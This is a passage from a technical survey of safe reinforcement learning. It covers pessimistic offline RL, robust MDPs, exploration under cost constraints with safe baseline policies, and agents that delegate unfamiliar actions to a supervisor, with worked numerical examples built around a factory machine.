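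The rule also covers only one kind of harm. A robot that knocks someone over can still satisfy it by driving home afterwards. Preventing such collisions requires a separate limit on costs, which a later section describes.

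## Pessimism when no new data can be gathered

In medicine and autonomous driving, trial and error can be too dangerous even for an agent that can probably return from the states it explores. But hospitals and car makers often have long records of what doctors and drivers did, and offline reinforcement learning uses such records. The agent receives a fixed dataset of states, actions, rewards and next states, and has to choose a policy without trying any actions itself. In this setting, planning for the worst plausible model works better than planning for the best one.

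### Mistakes that no trial corrects

In the earlier slot machine example, the optimistic player tried the arm with the lower average because it had fewer pulls, and switched back after nine more disappointing pulls. A player who has to commit to one arm from existing data never makes those nine pulls, so an optimistic player would be stuck with the arm that has less data. A pessimistic player compares the worst plausible payoffs instead. These lower limits are 0.46 for the well-tried arm and 0.23 for the other, so the pessimistic player chooses the well-tried arm.

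Choosing the arm with the highest average reward in the dataset isn't safe either. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, describe a bandit whose best arm always gives a reward of 0.5, while every other arm gives 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise 0. If the dataset contains a single pull of each of ten poor arms, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them gave 1 and so has the highest average. They prove that for any dataset size of at least 500, there is a bandit problem in which the best arm accounts for about 90% of the data, yet choosing the arm with the highest average gives an expected reward almost 0.3 per pull below the best arm's.

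Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, trace this loss to its source in a general MDP. Let ι(s, a) be the amount by which the agent's estimate for a state-action pair is too low, given its own values for the next states. If the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, then

loss ≤ (sum of ι along the optimal policy's path) − (sum of ι along the chosen policy's path),

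where both sums are expected values. The second sum causes the trouble. The agent chose its policy using the same data that produced the errors, so the policy tends to pass through pairs whose values are too high. Jin and colleagues call this "spurious correlation".

Suppose that for each state-action pair the agent has a number Γ at least as large as the error in its estimate. If the agent adds Γ to each estimate, no estimate is too low, and the loss is at most twice the sum of Γ along the path of the chosen policy. If it subtracts Γ instead, no estimate is too high, and the same bound holds with the sum taken along the path of the optimal policy.

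The first bound is useful when the agent can explore, because following the chosen policy produces data that shrink Γ along its path. With a fixed dataset, Γ never shrinks, and the chosen policy may lead through the state-action pairs with the least data. The second bound depends only on how much data there is about the optimal policy. Chi and colleagues stress that pessimism and optimism work for very different reasons, even though the two formulas differ by a sign.

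### Value iteration with a penalty

For discounted rewards, Rashidinejad and colleagues propose VI-LCB, value iteration with lower confidence bounds. Its central equation is

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) − b(s, a) + γ Σ p̂(s′)V(s′),

which is MBIE-EB with the bonus turned into a penalty b. MBIE starts all values at the maximum, whereas VI-LCB starts them at zero and lets them rise. If planning stops early, the values are still not too high, provided the penalties cover the errors.

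A planner that uses confidence balls can do the same by moving probability from the best next state to the worst. For the factory machine's 100 runs at full speed, it moves half the radius, or 0.155 of probability, from Good to Broken. This changes the distribution from (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) to about (0.445, 0.300, 0.255) and lowers the average value of the next state from 7.5 to about 5.95, compared with the optimistic value of 8.77.

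The pessimistic agent thus plans for a breakdown in one run out of four, although breakdowns occurred in one in ten logged runs. Half speed has 1,000 runs of data, so its average falls only from 8.0 to 7.5. If both speeds earn the same immediate reward, the pessimistic agent chooses half speed, whereas the optimist chose full speed.

The difference is largest for actions missing from the dataset. MBIE assigns the maximum value of 10 to the untried lever that destroys the machine. VI-LCB assigns it zero, so the agent won't pull it if some other action has a positive value.

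### What the data have to cover

The guarantees depend on how well the dataset covers a policy. Rashidinejad and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient C. For each state-action pair, they divide the share of time the policy spends on the pair, with early steps weighted more heavily by the discount factor, by the pair's share of the dataset. C is the largest of these ratios. If the best policy spends 60% of its time running a Good machine at full speed, and such runs make up 6% of the dataset, C is at least 10. If the policy itself generated the dataset, C is 1. If the policy visits a pair that never appears in the dataset, C is infinite and there is no useful guarantee.

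The bounds usually use the optimal policy's coefficient, C*, but the argument works for any other policy too. Suppose the operator never ran a Slow machine at full speed. The agent can't learn whether that would be worthwhile, but with enough data it will do about as well as the best policy the log covers.

Jin and colleagues bound the loss by twice the expected sum of the penalties along the optimal policy's path, without using a coverage coefficient. If each of 20 steps on that path carries a penalty of 0.1, the loss is at most 4, however large the penalties are elsewhere. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the discounted form, in which the penalty at step t is multiplied by γᵗ. Jin and colleagues also derive the penalty for linear MDPs, where the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. If K recorded episodes of H steps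 cover the optimal policy well, the loss is of order d^(3/2) · H²/√K, up to logarithmic factors.

For tabular MDPs with discounting, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the expected loss from N recorded transitions is at most of order

√(S · C* / ((1 − γ)⁵N)).

When C* is very close to 1, the loss shrinks as 1/N instead, about as fast as if the agent imitated an expert. VI-LCB splits the dataset and uses a fresh part in every round of value iteration, so the values from earlier rounds are independent of the data used in the current round. This avoids the extra factor of S that a confidence ball would bring.

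Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reuse the whole dataset in every round and base the penalty on the observed variance. To come within ε of the optimum, their version needs on the order of

S · C* / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

transitions, up to logarithms, and they prove that no algorithm can need fewer in the worst case. With three states, C* = 10, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, this formula gives 30,000, while the earlier bound corresponds to 3 million. A variance-reduced form of Q-learning, which learns values without a model, comes to 330,000 and reaches the best rate only when ε is at most 1 − γ. The rate that Li and colleagues prove holds for every ε, so it has no burn-in.

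They also refine the coefficient by capping the share of a policy's time counted for any one state-action pair at 1/S. In the machine example, this lowers the ratio for full speed in Good from 10 to 5.6. If the dataset is spread evenly over all SA pairs, the refined coefficient is at most A. The bound is then SA/((1 − γ)³ε²), which is the best possible rate for an agent with a simulator that can sample any pair.

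As with the online algorithms, these rates leave out large constants. Chi and colleagues give 144 as an example of the constant in the penalty. With that constant, 10,000 recorded transitions and δ = 0.05, a state-action pair must appear in about 4,200 of the transitions before its penalty falls below the highest possible value. Until then its estimated value is zero, however high its recorded rewards.

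All these bounds also assume that the log describes the MDP in which the agent will act. Jin and colleagues allow the person who collected the data to choose actions in any way, even in response to earlier results. But given the recorded state and action, the outcome must not depend on anything else that influenced the choice. Suppose the machine sounded healthy on half the days, and the operator ran it at full speed only on those days but didn't record how it sounded. If full speed causes a breakdown 5% of the time on those days and 35% of the time on the others, the breakdown rate at full speed will be 5% in the log but 20% for an agent that always runs the machine at full speed.

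### Neural networks and recent results

Two early neural-network versions of model-based pessimism appeared in 2020, MOPO by Yu and colleagues and MOReL by Kidambi and colleagues. Both train several networks to predict the next state and derive a measure of uncertainty from them. MOPO subtracts this measure from the reward. In MOReL's model, any state-action pair above an uncertainty threshold leads to a halting state with a low reward. Both did well in experiments, but the bound of Jin and colleagues requires the uncertainty measure to exceed the actual error, and neither method guarantees this. Rashidinejad and colleagues note that model-based methods of this kind tended to do better on randomly collected data, while methods that keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour tended to do better on nearly expert data.

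The best rate for tabular MDPs is largely settled. In their 2025 tutorial, Chi and colleagues present the bounds of Li and colleagues as matching up to logarithmic factors. They describe optimism and pessimism in tuning language models as an active research area. In that setting, a reward model learned from human preferences replaces the unknown MDP, and the standard method ignores the uncertainty in the reward model. Cen and colleagues propose a fitting step that accounts for whether developers can collect new preferences. If they can, it favours reward models under which the best policy would score high, and if they can't, it favours reward models under which the best policy would score low. The two versions differ only in the sign of one term.

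### Missing data and a changing world

Planning for the worst model in a set is older than offline pessimism. A robust MDP replaces each transition distribution with a set of distributions, and the planner solves

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min_p Σ p(s′)V(s′),

with the minimum over the set for that pair. The machine's pessimistic value of 5.95 comes from exactly this minimum. What matters is where the set comes from.

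A set that reflects missing data shrinks as data accumulate. After 10,000 runs with the same frequencies, half the machine's radius is 0.015 instead of 0.155, and the pessimistic value rises from 5.95 to 7.35. With unlimited data, the value would reach 7.5 because pessimism would no longer lower it.

An uncertainty set that allows for changes in the machine must stay the same size however many runs are recorded, because past runs do not limit how far the machine may change later. Suppose the bearing wears out and the true probabilities become (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), which makes the average next-state value 5.0. The pessimistic value computed from 100 earlier runs is too high, and the one computed from 10,000 is even higher. To cover the worn bearing, the designer must allow in advance for up to 0.3 of the probability to move. The planner then values full speed at 4.5, which is below the true 5.0,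 but it also uses this low value while the bearing is sound.

Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, study sets of this second kind. The agent samples from a nominal model, and its policy has to do well in the worst model within a preset radius σ, which limits how much probability may move. They prove that the best worst-case average reward is lower than the best nominal average reward by at most σ times the nominal bias span.

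The two-state machine shows that this limit can be exact. It normally never stops, restarts with probability 0.05 and has a bias span of 20. If σ is 0.01, the worst model stops the machine on 1% of steps and cuts the restart probability to 0.04. The machine then works 80% of the time, so the loss is 0.2, which equals σ times the bias span (0.01 × 20). As σ approaches 0.05, the set becomes wide enough to include models in which restarts almost never succeed, and the worst-case average of every policy falls towards zero.

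More data improve the agent's knowledge of the nominal model but don't reduce this loss. If the operator can tolerate an error larger than the loss, an ordinary plan for the nominal model is good enough. For a smaller error ε, Yang and colleagues show that the agent needs on the order of

SA · [min(H₀, H_σ) + σH_σ²] / ε²

samples, where H₀ and H_σ are the bias spans in the nominal and the robust problem. In this example both are 20, so the bracket is 24, against 20 without the robust term.

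With discounted rewards, robust planning can need less data than ordinary planning. Chi and colleagues report that for sets of this shape, the number of samples needed falls by a factor of σ/(1 − γ) once σ exceeds 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, that is a factor of ten. The robust policy may still earn less than an ordinary one if the environment does not change.

An agent can also combine optimism and pessimism. The method of Suilen and colleagues explores optimistically, because that finds useful data faster. Whenever the operator stops exploration, the method returns a policy planned for the worst case within the current intervals, along with that policy's worst-case performance. If this performance is too low, the operator can let exploration continue.

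### Is pessimism too cautious?

A pessimistic agent can reject an action that is almost certainly better. Suppose the 100 runs at full speed had gone better, with 85 ending Good, 10 Slow and 5 Broken, for an average of 9.0. Half speed still averages 8.0 over 1,000 runs. The difference is more than three times its standard error, but the confidence balls give pessimistic values of 7.45 for full speed and 7.51 for half speed, so the agent chooses half speed.

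This result is partly due to the width of the ball. If the values 10, 5 and 0 are fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality with the same 5% error limits the error in the average to 1.36 for full speed and 0.43 for half speed. The pessimistic values are then 7.64 and 7.57, so the agent chooses full speed. Li and colleagues' penalty is of this narrower type, but its large constant would cancel the advantage here.

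Rashidinejad and colleagues show, using slot machines, that pessimism isn't always the best method, even with a well-chosen penalty. If the best arm accounts for more than half of the dataset, the player can ignore the payoffs and choose the arm with the most pulls. With 100 pulls and the best arm at two thirds of the data, this rule's expected loss is below 0.003. The loss shrinks exponentially with the number of pulls, N, while the bound for the pessimistic rule shrinks only as 1/√N.

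But the popular arm is a poor choice if the people who made the log usually chose badly. With a very large penalty, the pessimistic rule behaves like the popularity rule, and with a very small one it picks the arm with the highest average. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single penalty is optimal both for logs of mostly good choices and for logs of mostly bad ones. This problem disappears in contextual bandits with at least two states, where the best arm depends on a state that the player can see but not influence. There the pessimistic rule has the best possible rate at every level of coverage, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing that level. They conjecture the same for MDPs, but their proof leaves a gap when the dataset is close to expert data without being almost perfect.

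Whether pessimism is better than optimism also depends on the criterion used to compare them. Suppose one arm is known to give a reward of 0.5, and the dataset contains no pulls of the other, whose reward could be anything from 0 to 1. A pessimistic rule chooses the known arm and has a regret of 0.5 if the other arm's reward is 1, while an optimistic rule chooses the unknown arm and has the same regret if its reward is 0. Neither rule is better when judged by worst-case regret.

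Pessimism performs better only when the performance criterion accounts for coverage, because its large losses occur only where the best action is missing or rare in the data. That criterion is reasonable if competent people collected the data, since they will have used most of the good actions. It is less convincing if they avoided a good action out of habit. The pessimistic agent will then avoid that action too, and no amount of further data from the same people will change its policy.

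## Exploring under safety constraints

An agent that learns on a working machine can gather new data, but some of its trials may do damage. An agent that is pessimistic about everything learns little, while one that is optimistic about everything does damage in finding out which actions are harmful. Most methods for this setting therefore make the agent optimistic about an action's reward and pessimistic about the harm it may do.

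### A cost and a limit

A constrained MDP gives each state-action pair a cost as well as a reward, and sets a limit d on the expected total cost. In episodes of H steps, the agent looks for the policy that maximises

E[r₁ + … + r_H] subject to E[c₁ + … + c_H] ≤ d.

For the factory machine, the cost could be 1 if a run ends in a breakdown and 0 otherwise, with d = 0.15. The machine may then break in at most 15% of runs on average. For simplicity, each run is a one-step episode, after which a mechanic restores the machine to Good.

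The designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every breakdown. But the penalty that keeps breakdowns at 15% depends on the breakdown probabilities, which the agent does not know yet.

Ordinary value iteration cannot handle such a limit. It picks the best action in each state separately, whereas under a shared limit the risk the agent can take in one state depends on the risks it takes in others. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, use the standard alternative, a linear program. Its variables are the state-action frequencies q_h(s, a), meaning the probability that the agent is in state s at step h and takes action a there. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. Optimism about reward and pessimism about cost only change the weights:

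maximise Σ q_h(s, a) · [average reward + bonus]

subject to Σ q_h(s, a) · [average cost + penalty] ≤ d.

The bonus and the penalty both shrink as the agent tries the pair more often. The frequencies also have to fit the transition probabilities, so for every state and every step after the first,

Σ_a q_h(s, a) = Σ p̂(s | s′, a′) · q_{h−1}(s′, a′).

The frequencies at the first step must match the starting state, and no frequency at any step may be negative. At step h, the agent then takes action a in state s with probability q_h(s, a) divided by the sum of q_h(s, b) over all actions b. With three states, two actions and 20 steps, the program has 120 variables.

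### Permission for the first trial

Suppose 10 of 100 runs at full speed have broken the machine. The observed rate of 10% is well within the 15% limit. But a one-sided 95% Hoeffding interval adds √(ln 20/(2 × 100)), or about 12 percentage points, so the true rate could be as high as 22%, and a pessimistic agent is not allowed to run at full speed every time. If the observed rate stayed at 10%, the upper bound would fall to 15% after about 600 runs. The exact binomial bound is tighter. It is 16.4% after 100 runs and would fall to 15% after about 150.

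If the operator applies the 15% limit to every run, the agent cannot make the 500 additional trials it needs to show that full speed is safe, because it must show this before making any of them. An untried action is even further from being allowed, because the upper limit on its estimated breakdown probability starts at 100% and would not fall below 15% even after 66 runs without a breakdown.

A limit on the average over all runs leaves more room, provided the agent knows a safe policy. Suppose 5% of 1,000 runs at half speed ended in a breakdown, so the upper limit for half speed is 8.9%. Suppose also that a run earns 1 at full speed and 0.5 at half speed. The linear program then has two frequencies that add up to 1, and it maximises

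q_full + 0.5 · q_half subject to 0.222 · q_full + 0.089 · q_half ≤ 0.15.

The solution is to run at full speed in 46% of runs, chosen at random. In a constrained MDP, unlike an ordinary one, the best policy may have to be random. Even with no data on full speed, the agent could use it in one run out of fifteen, because half speed leaves enough of the limit unused to allow for a breakdown in every one of those runs. If the observed rates then stayed at 10% and 5%, the agent could run at full speed every time after a little over 1,000 total runs, ignoring the wider intervals that repeated checks require.

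Exploring this way requires a margin between the cost of the safe policy and the limit. If half speed might break the machine in 15% of runs, the agent could not try anything else. Without that margin, the agent needs evidence about an action before trying it, such as data from a similar action or machine.

### Violations that shrink over time

OptCMDP, an algorithm by Efroni and colleagues, does not need a known safe policy but allows some constraint violations. It adapts UCRL2 to constrained MDPs and is optimistic about both reward and cost. Because it plans with the lowest plausible costs, the true optimal policy always remains among the permitted ones, and the planned reward is at least as high as that policy's.

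The agent also chooses the most favourable plausible transition probabilities. To fit this choice into a linear program, Efroni and colleagues replace q_h(s, a) with the frequency z_h(s, a, s′) of each complete transition. Dividing z_h(s, a, s′) by its sum over s′ gives the assumed transition probability, which two linear inequalities keep within its confidence interval. This increases the number of variables from the order of SAH to the order of S²AH. A simpler version uses the observed transition probabilities and adds a bonus. It needs only on the order of SAH variables but worsens the terms that dominate early in learning.

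Optimism about costs can lead to many violations early on. Suppose the true breakdown rate at full speed is 20%. The lower confidence bound stays below the 15% limit for about 600 runs, so the agent uses full speed in all of them. The machine breaks about 120 times, while the 15% limit allows 90. After that, the agent starts to mix in half speed, and its error in estimating the breakdown rate shrinks roughly as 1/√K over K episodes. The excess per episode shrinks at the same rate, so the total excess grows as √K. Efroni and colleagues prove this √K rate for both the regret and the violations in any constrained MDP with at least one permitted policy.

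### Violations that cancel

That bound adds up the excess cost of every episode that exceeds the limit and counts the others as zero. A weaker measure adds up the signed differences from the limit, so a cautious episode offsets a dangerous one. If the limit is 15% and an agent breaks the machine in 25% of the first 100 episodes and 5% of the next 100, the signed sum is zero. Without cancellation, the violation is 100 × 0.10, or ten more breakdowns than the limit allowed in the first 100 episodes.

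Some algorithms replace the limit on cost with a penalty. They subtract λ times the cost from the reward, raising λ when the cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. With λ fixed, the problem is an ordinary MDP, so the agent can plan by value iteration without a linear program. For their algorithms of this type, Efroni and colleagues bound only the weaker measure, the signed sum of violations. They believe this reflects a real weakness of the algorithms and not just their method of proof.

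Suppose the machine's true breakdown rates are 20% at full speed and 5% at half speed. The best permitted policy uses full speed in two thirds of episodes, which meets the 15% limit exactly (2/3 × 20% + 1/3 × 5% = 15%). But the best plan is always full speed when the penalty per breakdown is below 3.33, and always half speed when it is higher. An agent that plans using the current penalty therefore alternates between the two. To earn as much as the best permitted policy, it has to run at full speed in about two thirds of the episodes, each of which exceeds the limit by 5 percentage points. The signed sum of violations can stay near zero indefinitely, while the sum without cancellation grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

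*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents OptPess-PrimalDual, an algorithm that uses an adjustable penalty on cost and also tightens the limit by an amount that shrinks over time. The paper proves that total violation stays below a constant, however long the run, if the agent knows the cost of some policy strictly below the limit. The agent does not need to know the policy itself. However, the total is a signed sum, so episodes below the limit offset episodes above it. The paper describes the algorithm as violating the constraint during the initial episodes, but the algorithm takes the single best action under the current penalty, so in the machine example it would keep violating the limit in most episodes. Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm. A factory can offset a month of heavy wear with a month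 of light use, but giving one patient a low dose does not help another who received an overdose.

### Starting from a safe policy

Liu and colleagues' other algorithm, OptPess-LP, stays within the limit in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. It must be given a policy whose expected cost c⁰ is strictly below the limit d. In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) make the same assumption and call the policy a safe baseline policy. They point out that such a policy is necessary if the constraint has to hold from the first episode, when the agent has no data.

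OptPess-LP follows the baseline until its pessimistic estimate of the baseline's cost falls below the midpoint between c⁰ and d. From then on it solves the linear program given earlier. The penalty on each state-action pair is (1 + HS)β, where β is a confidence radius that shrinks as 1/√N. The first β covers error in the estimated cost, and the remaining HSβ covers error in the estimated transitions, since each of S probabilities may be off by β and each error can affect up to H steps of later costs.

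Pessimism complicates the regret proof because it may initially rule out the best policy as too dangerous. The usual argument that the plan's estimated reward is at least the optimal reward then fails. Liu and colleagues address this by mixing the best policy with enough of the baseline to pass the pessimistic test, then enlarging the reward bonus to offset the reward lost by mixing. The bonus has to grow as the margin d − c⁰ shrinks, because a smaller margin allows less of the best policy in the mixture.

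In the machine example, with S = 3, H = 1 and a margin of 0.10, the penalty is 4β and the bonus is 164β. With δ = 0.05 and a million planned episodes, the agent runs at half speed about 144,000 times before it may try anything else. Most of that wait is due to the transition part of the penalty, which is unnecessary when an episode has one step.

Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP and found that it followed the baseline policy for very long stretches. Their algorithm, DOPE ("doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration"), keeps the bonus and the penalty but also lets the agent choose the most favourable plausible transition probabilities, as OptCMDP does. More policies then pass the test, so the agent explores sooner. The favourable probabilities can understate a policy's cost, but Bura and colleagues prove that the penalty is at least as large as this understatement, so the true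 cost stays within the limit as long as the confidence intervals contain the true values.

The table compares the main terms for K episodes, without logarithms. The margin between the limit and the safe policy's cost is m. For OptCMDP, the table uses the rate that Liu and colleagues list; Bura and colleagues list a rate smaller by a factor of √S.

| Algorithm | Safety knowledge needed | Regret | Violations |
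|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | None | H²√(S³AK) | Grow as √K, without cancellation |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | Cost of some safe policy | (H³/m)√(S³AK) | Signed sum stays bounded |
| OptPess-LP | A safe policy and its cost | (H³/m)√(S³AK) | None |
| DOPE | A safe policy and its cost | (H³/m)S√(AK) | None |

Bura and colleagues tested DOPE on a simulated media player whose video cuts out when its buffer is empty. At each of ten steps per episode, the agent chooses between a fast connection, which delivers a packet 90% of the time, and a slow one, which delivers one 10% of the time. It may use the fast connection at most five times per episode on average. Over 20 runs, OptCMDP had the lowest regret but clearly broke this limit, while DOPE and OptPess-LP never did. DOPE's regret grew linearly while it followed the baseline policy, then slowed towards √K growth. OptPess-LP's regret was still growing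 linearly at the end of the runs.

The baseline in these tests was the best policy for a limit one fifth as high, which the researchers computed from the true model. A real operator would have to take the baseline from existing practice and estimate its cost from records. Bura and colleagues also tried baselines closer to the limit and found somewhat lower regret, even though the bounds get worse as the margin shrinks. A less cautious baseline loses less reward while the agent is following it.

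"No violations" means that the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, so a policy can meet the limit and still break the machine in 15% of runs. These guarantees also assume that every episode starts afresh, so they do not cover permanent damage to the machine.

### Widening a region known to be safe

When a single failure is unacceptable, safe trials cannot make up for a dangerous one, so an agent must know that an action is safe before taking it. Evidence from similar states or actions can show this if the designer can specify how much their outcomes may differ.

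Suppose the factory owns an old machine of the same model that nobody minds breaking. If the two machines behave identically, 600 full-speed runs on the old one with 60 breakdowns would be enough to allow full speed on the new one. If the breakdown rates may differ by up to 2 percentage points, the upper limit on the old machine's breakdown rate has to fall to 13%, which takes about 1,660 runs. If the rates may differ by up to 5 points, no number of runs is enough.

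*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* applies this idea to neighbouring places on a map. In its algorithm, SafeMDP, every state has an unknown safety value, and the agent may enter only states where this value is at least a threshold h. The agent measures the value at selected states, not at every state it passes through. The designer supplies a constant L that limits how much this value can change per unit of distance. A state s then counts as safe if some state s′ in the known region satisfies

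(lowest plausible value at s′) − L · (distance from s′ to s) ≥ h.

For example, if the value at s′ is at least 0.8, the threshold is 0.5 and the value changes by at most 0.1 per metre, every state within three metres of s′ is safe. The agent enters a state only if it is safe by this test, can be reached in one step from the known region, and has a safe way back.

SafeMDP uses pessimistic safety estimates to decide which states the agent may enter and optimistic ones to decide which of those are worth visiting. It looks for states where a measurement at the top of the plausible range would prove some new state safe, then takes the shortest safe path to the most uncertain of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state and, after a finite number of measurements, has found every state that can be certified safe from its starting region to a chosen accuracy. The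 proof requires known, deterministic transitions, so the agent has to learn only the safety values.

In a simulation of a rover on a 120 by 70 metre patch of Mars, the agent explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds without attempting an unsafe slope. A version that did not check for a safe way back soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. A version that ignored the slope limit crossed a crater rim. A version that always went to the most uncertain safe place, whether or not a measurement there could expand the known safe region, stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

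The simulation used an interval of about 1.4 standard deviations either side of the estimate, which is narrower than the theorem's interval and made the rover much less cautious. If the statistical model is right, the true value lies below such an interval about 8% of the time. The researchers also tuned the model to the terrain and left a safety margin by setting the threshold at a slope of 25 degrees, although the rover can climb 30.

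### Transferring evidence by analogy

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) extends MBIE to safe exploration when actions have random and unknown results, a case SafeMDP does not cover. Its example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two towers. Position x on the practice rope and position x on the real one are different states, but the same step moves the walker in the same way on both.

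The designer gives the agent a list of such analogies. An analogy between two state-action pairs consists of a mapping between their next states and an upper bound Δ on the L1 distance between their transition distributions under that mapping. If the agent has tried one pair often enough for a confidence radius of 0.05, and Δ is 0.02, the other pair's distribution lies within 0.07 of the mapped estimate, even if the agent has never tried that second pair.

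The analogous safe-state exploration (ASE) algorithm computes an optimistic policy as MBIE does and works out which state-action pairs that policy would visit. If all of them are known to be safe, the agent follows the policy. Otherwise, it explores known safe pairs whose analogies would help to show that the next steps of the optimistic policy are safe. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs, and the number of steps on which it is more than ε worse than the best safe policy is polynomial in the relevant quantities. The safety guarantee is stricter than a limit on the risk at each step, because small risks add up over a long run.

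The guarantee rests on five assumptions, besides correct analogies and a known list of immediately dangerous actions:

- The agent starts in a safe region where it can move around freely.
- It can also move freely within the whole set of state-action pairs from which a safe return is certain.
- Travel within any such region is reasonably fast. Some policy reaches any given state within a polynomial number of steps with probability at least one half.
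- Every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability τ.
- For each safe action at the edge of the known region, every unfamiliar step on the way back resembles something inside the region, with Δ at most τ/4.

The minimum probability, τ, lets the agent rule out a disaster completely. An L1 ball always allows a small chance of falling. But if every possible outcome has a probability of at least 1%, any given one would be missing from 459 trials less than 1% of the time. The designer has to know τ in advance, because the same trials cannot rule out a fall that happens once in 100,000 steps.

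The last assumption is the most demanding. For every step the agent may need on its way back, there must be a version it can practice safely. Roderick and colleagues argue that the agent needs an assumption this strong to match the best safe policy, since otherwise it may never be able to certify the actions that policy uses. A weaker assumption would be enough if the agent only had to stay safe.

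The tests of ASE used a grid of five islands surrounded by dangerous squares and a platform game in which a badly timed jump ends in a fall. The table gives the average number of dangerous states that ordinary algorithms entered, even though they had the same analogies as ASE to help them learn faster.

| Algorithm | Islands | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| R-max | 5,016 | 542 |
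| ε-greedy | 915 | 768 |
| ASE | 0 | 0 |

MBIE entered far fewer dangerous states than R-max, probably because it explores only states that might lie on the way to the goal. Versions of R-max and ε-greedy that kept to the certified region also stayed safe, but they took many more suboptimal steps than ASE. Both test problems used simple analogies, such as that a jump works the same way anywhere on the same type of surface. The tests therefore give little evidence of what happens when the designer gets an analogy wrong, for example by treating wet concrete like dry concrete. The confidence sets can then exclude the true dynamics, and the guarantee no longer holds.

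### Safe sets of policies

A robot arm or a car has continuous states and actions, so an agent cannot list the safe ones. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, widen a set of safe policies instead. The agent starts with at least one policy whose expected total cost is within the limit, which the designer might take from a simulator or from recorded demonstrations. It learns a model of how the system moves, with a measure of uncertainty, and computes the highest expected cost of each known policy under any plausible model. A new policy joins the set if

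(highest plausible cost of a known policy) + (distance between the two policies) ≤ d.

The distance is an upper bound on the difference in cost, based on how differently the two policies act and how strongly actions can affect the next state. This bound is very conservative. With episodes of 100 steps and costs of up to 1 per step, a margin of 1 admits only policies whose actions shift the next state by about a ten-thousandth of the standard deviation of the system's random noise. The set therefore grows in tiny increments, at least in theory.

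ActSafe, by As and colleagues, also separates learning about safety from earning reward. Suppose 60% speed earns slightly less than 50%, but data on 60% would show that 70% is safe, and 70% earns much more. An agent that is optimistic only about reward may never try 60%, because no speed it is currently allowed to use looks better than 50%. ActSafe therefore first spends a fixed number of episodes on the safe policies with the most uncertain results, whatever their reward, and then maximises reward.

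As and colleagues prove that if the system is smooth enough for a Gaussian process to model it, the agent stays within the expected-cost limit throughout learning, with high probability, and finds a nearly optimal policy in a finite number of episodes. They believe this is the first result to give both guarantees for model-based learning with continuous states and actions. For tasks where the agent sees only camera images, they replace the Gaussian process with a neural network and report significantly fewer violations than other methods. This is weaker than the theorem, which guarantees no violations with high probability.

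## Asking a supervisor before an unfamiliar action

For methods that never violate a safety limit, the designer must specify in advance a safe policy, a list of analogies or a limit on how fast safety can change from place to place. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that human knowledge is often too complex or too intuitive to write down. People can still demonstrate what they know, so an agent can instead ask a supervisor, or mentor, during the run.

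### Watching someone else choose the door

An agent in front of the two locking doors can't tell them apart until it has gone through one, but a supervisor who knows the right door can go through it for the agent. The supervisor doesn't have to be good at the task, as long as they avoid the wrong door.

Kosoy calls an advisor "ε-sane" if, in every state, it never takes an action that lowers the reward achievable in the long run and takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than ε. As before, waiting outside the doors earns 0.9 per step and the right door earns 1. An advisor who waits on 90% of steps and otherwise takes the right door is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1.

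The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which specifies the transition probabilities and the advisor's behaviour. It draws one at random according to its current beliefs, as in posterior sampling, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a number of steps. Before each action, the agent checks whether the advisor might take it under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because a sane advisor never takes a fatal one. Otherwise the agent delegates, letting the advisor act in its place while it watches. The agent also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

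If the agent draws the first world, it would go left at the doors. But the advisor never goes left in the second world, so the agent delegates instead. The advisor takes an average of ten delegations to go through the right door. The nine steps spent waiting lose 0.1 each, so the average total loss is 0.9, regardless of the run's length.

Kosoy discounts rewards, so 1/(1 − γ) replaces the length of the run. The regret is at most on the order of (1/(1 − γ))^(3/4), and the number of delegations is on the order of (1/(1 − γ))^(1/4). Ignoring constants, γ = 0.9999 gives a regret of 1,000 over an effective 10,000 steps, with ten delegations. But with ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and a value of 20 for a quantity similar to the bias span, the constants multiply the regret bound by at least 155 if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1 or more. The bound is then uninformative unless 1/(1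 − γ) exceeds about 580 million.

This regret compares the agent with the optimal policy, so always delegating would not be enough to keep it low. For example, no arm is fatal in a slot machine problem, so even an advisor who pulls arms at random is sane. The agent has to learn from its own rewards which of the safe actions are good.

### Planning for the worst likely world

Kosoy's guarantee requires the true world to be on a finite list. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list, which can include every world whose probabilities a computer could approximate. The worlds need not be MDPs, so their behaviour may depend on everything that has happened so far.

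The agent gives each world model a prior probability and updates it with Bayes' rule. At every step, it selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds β. It prefers the policy with the best worst-case value across these models.

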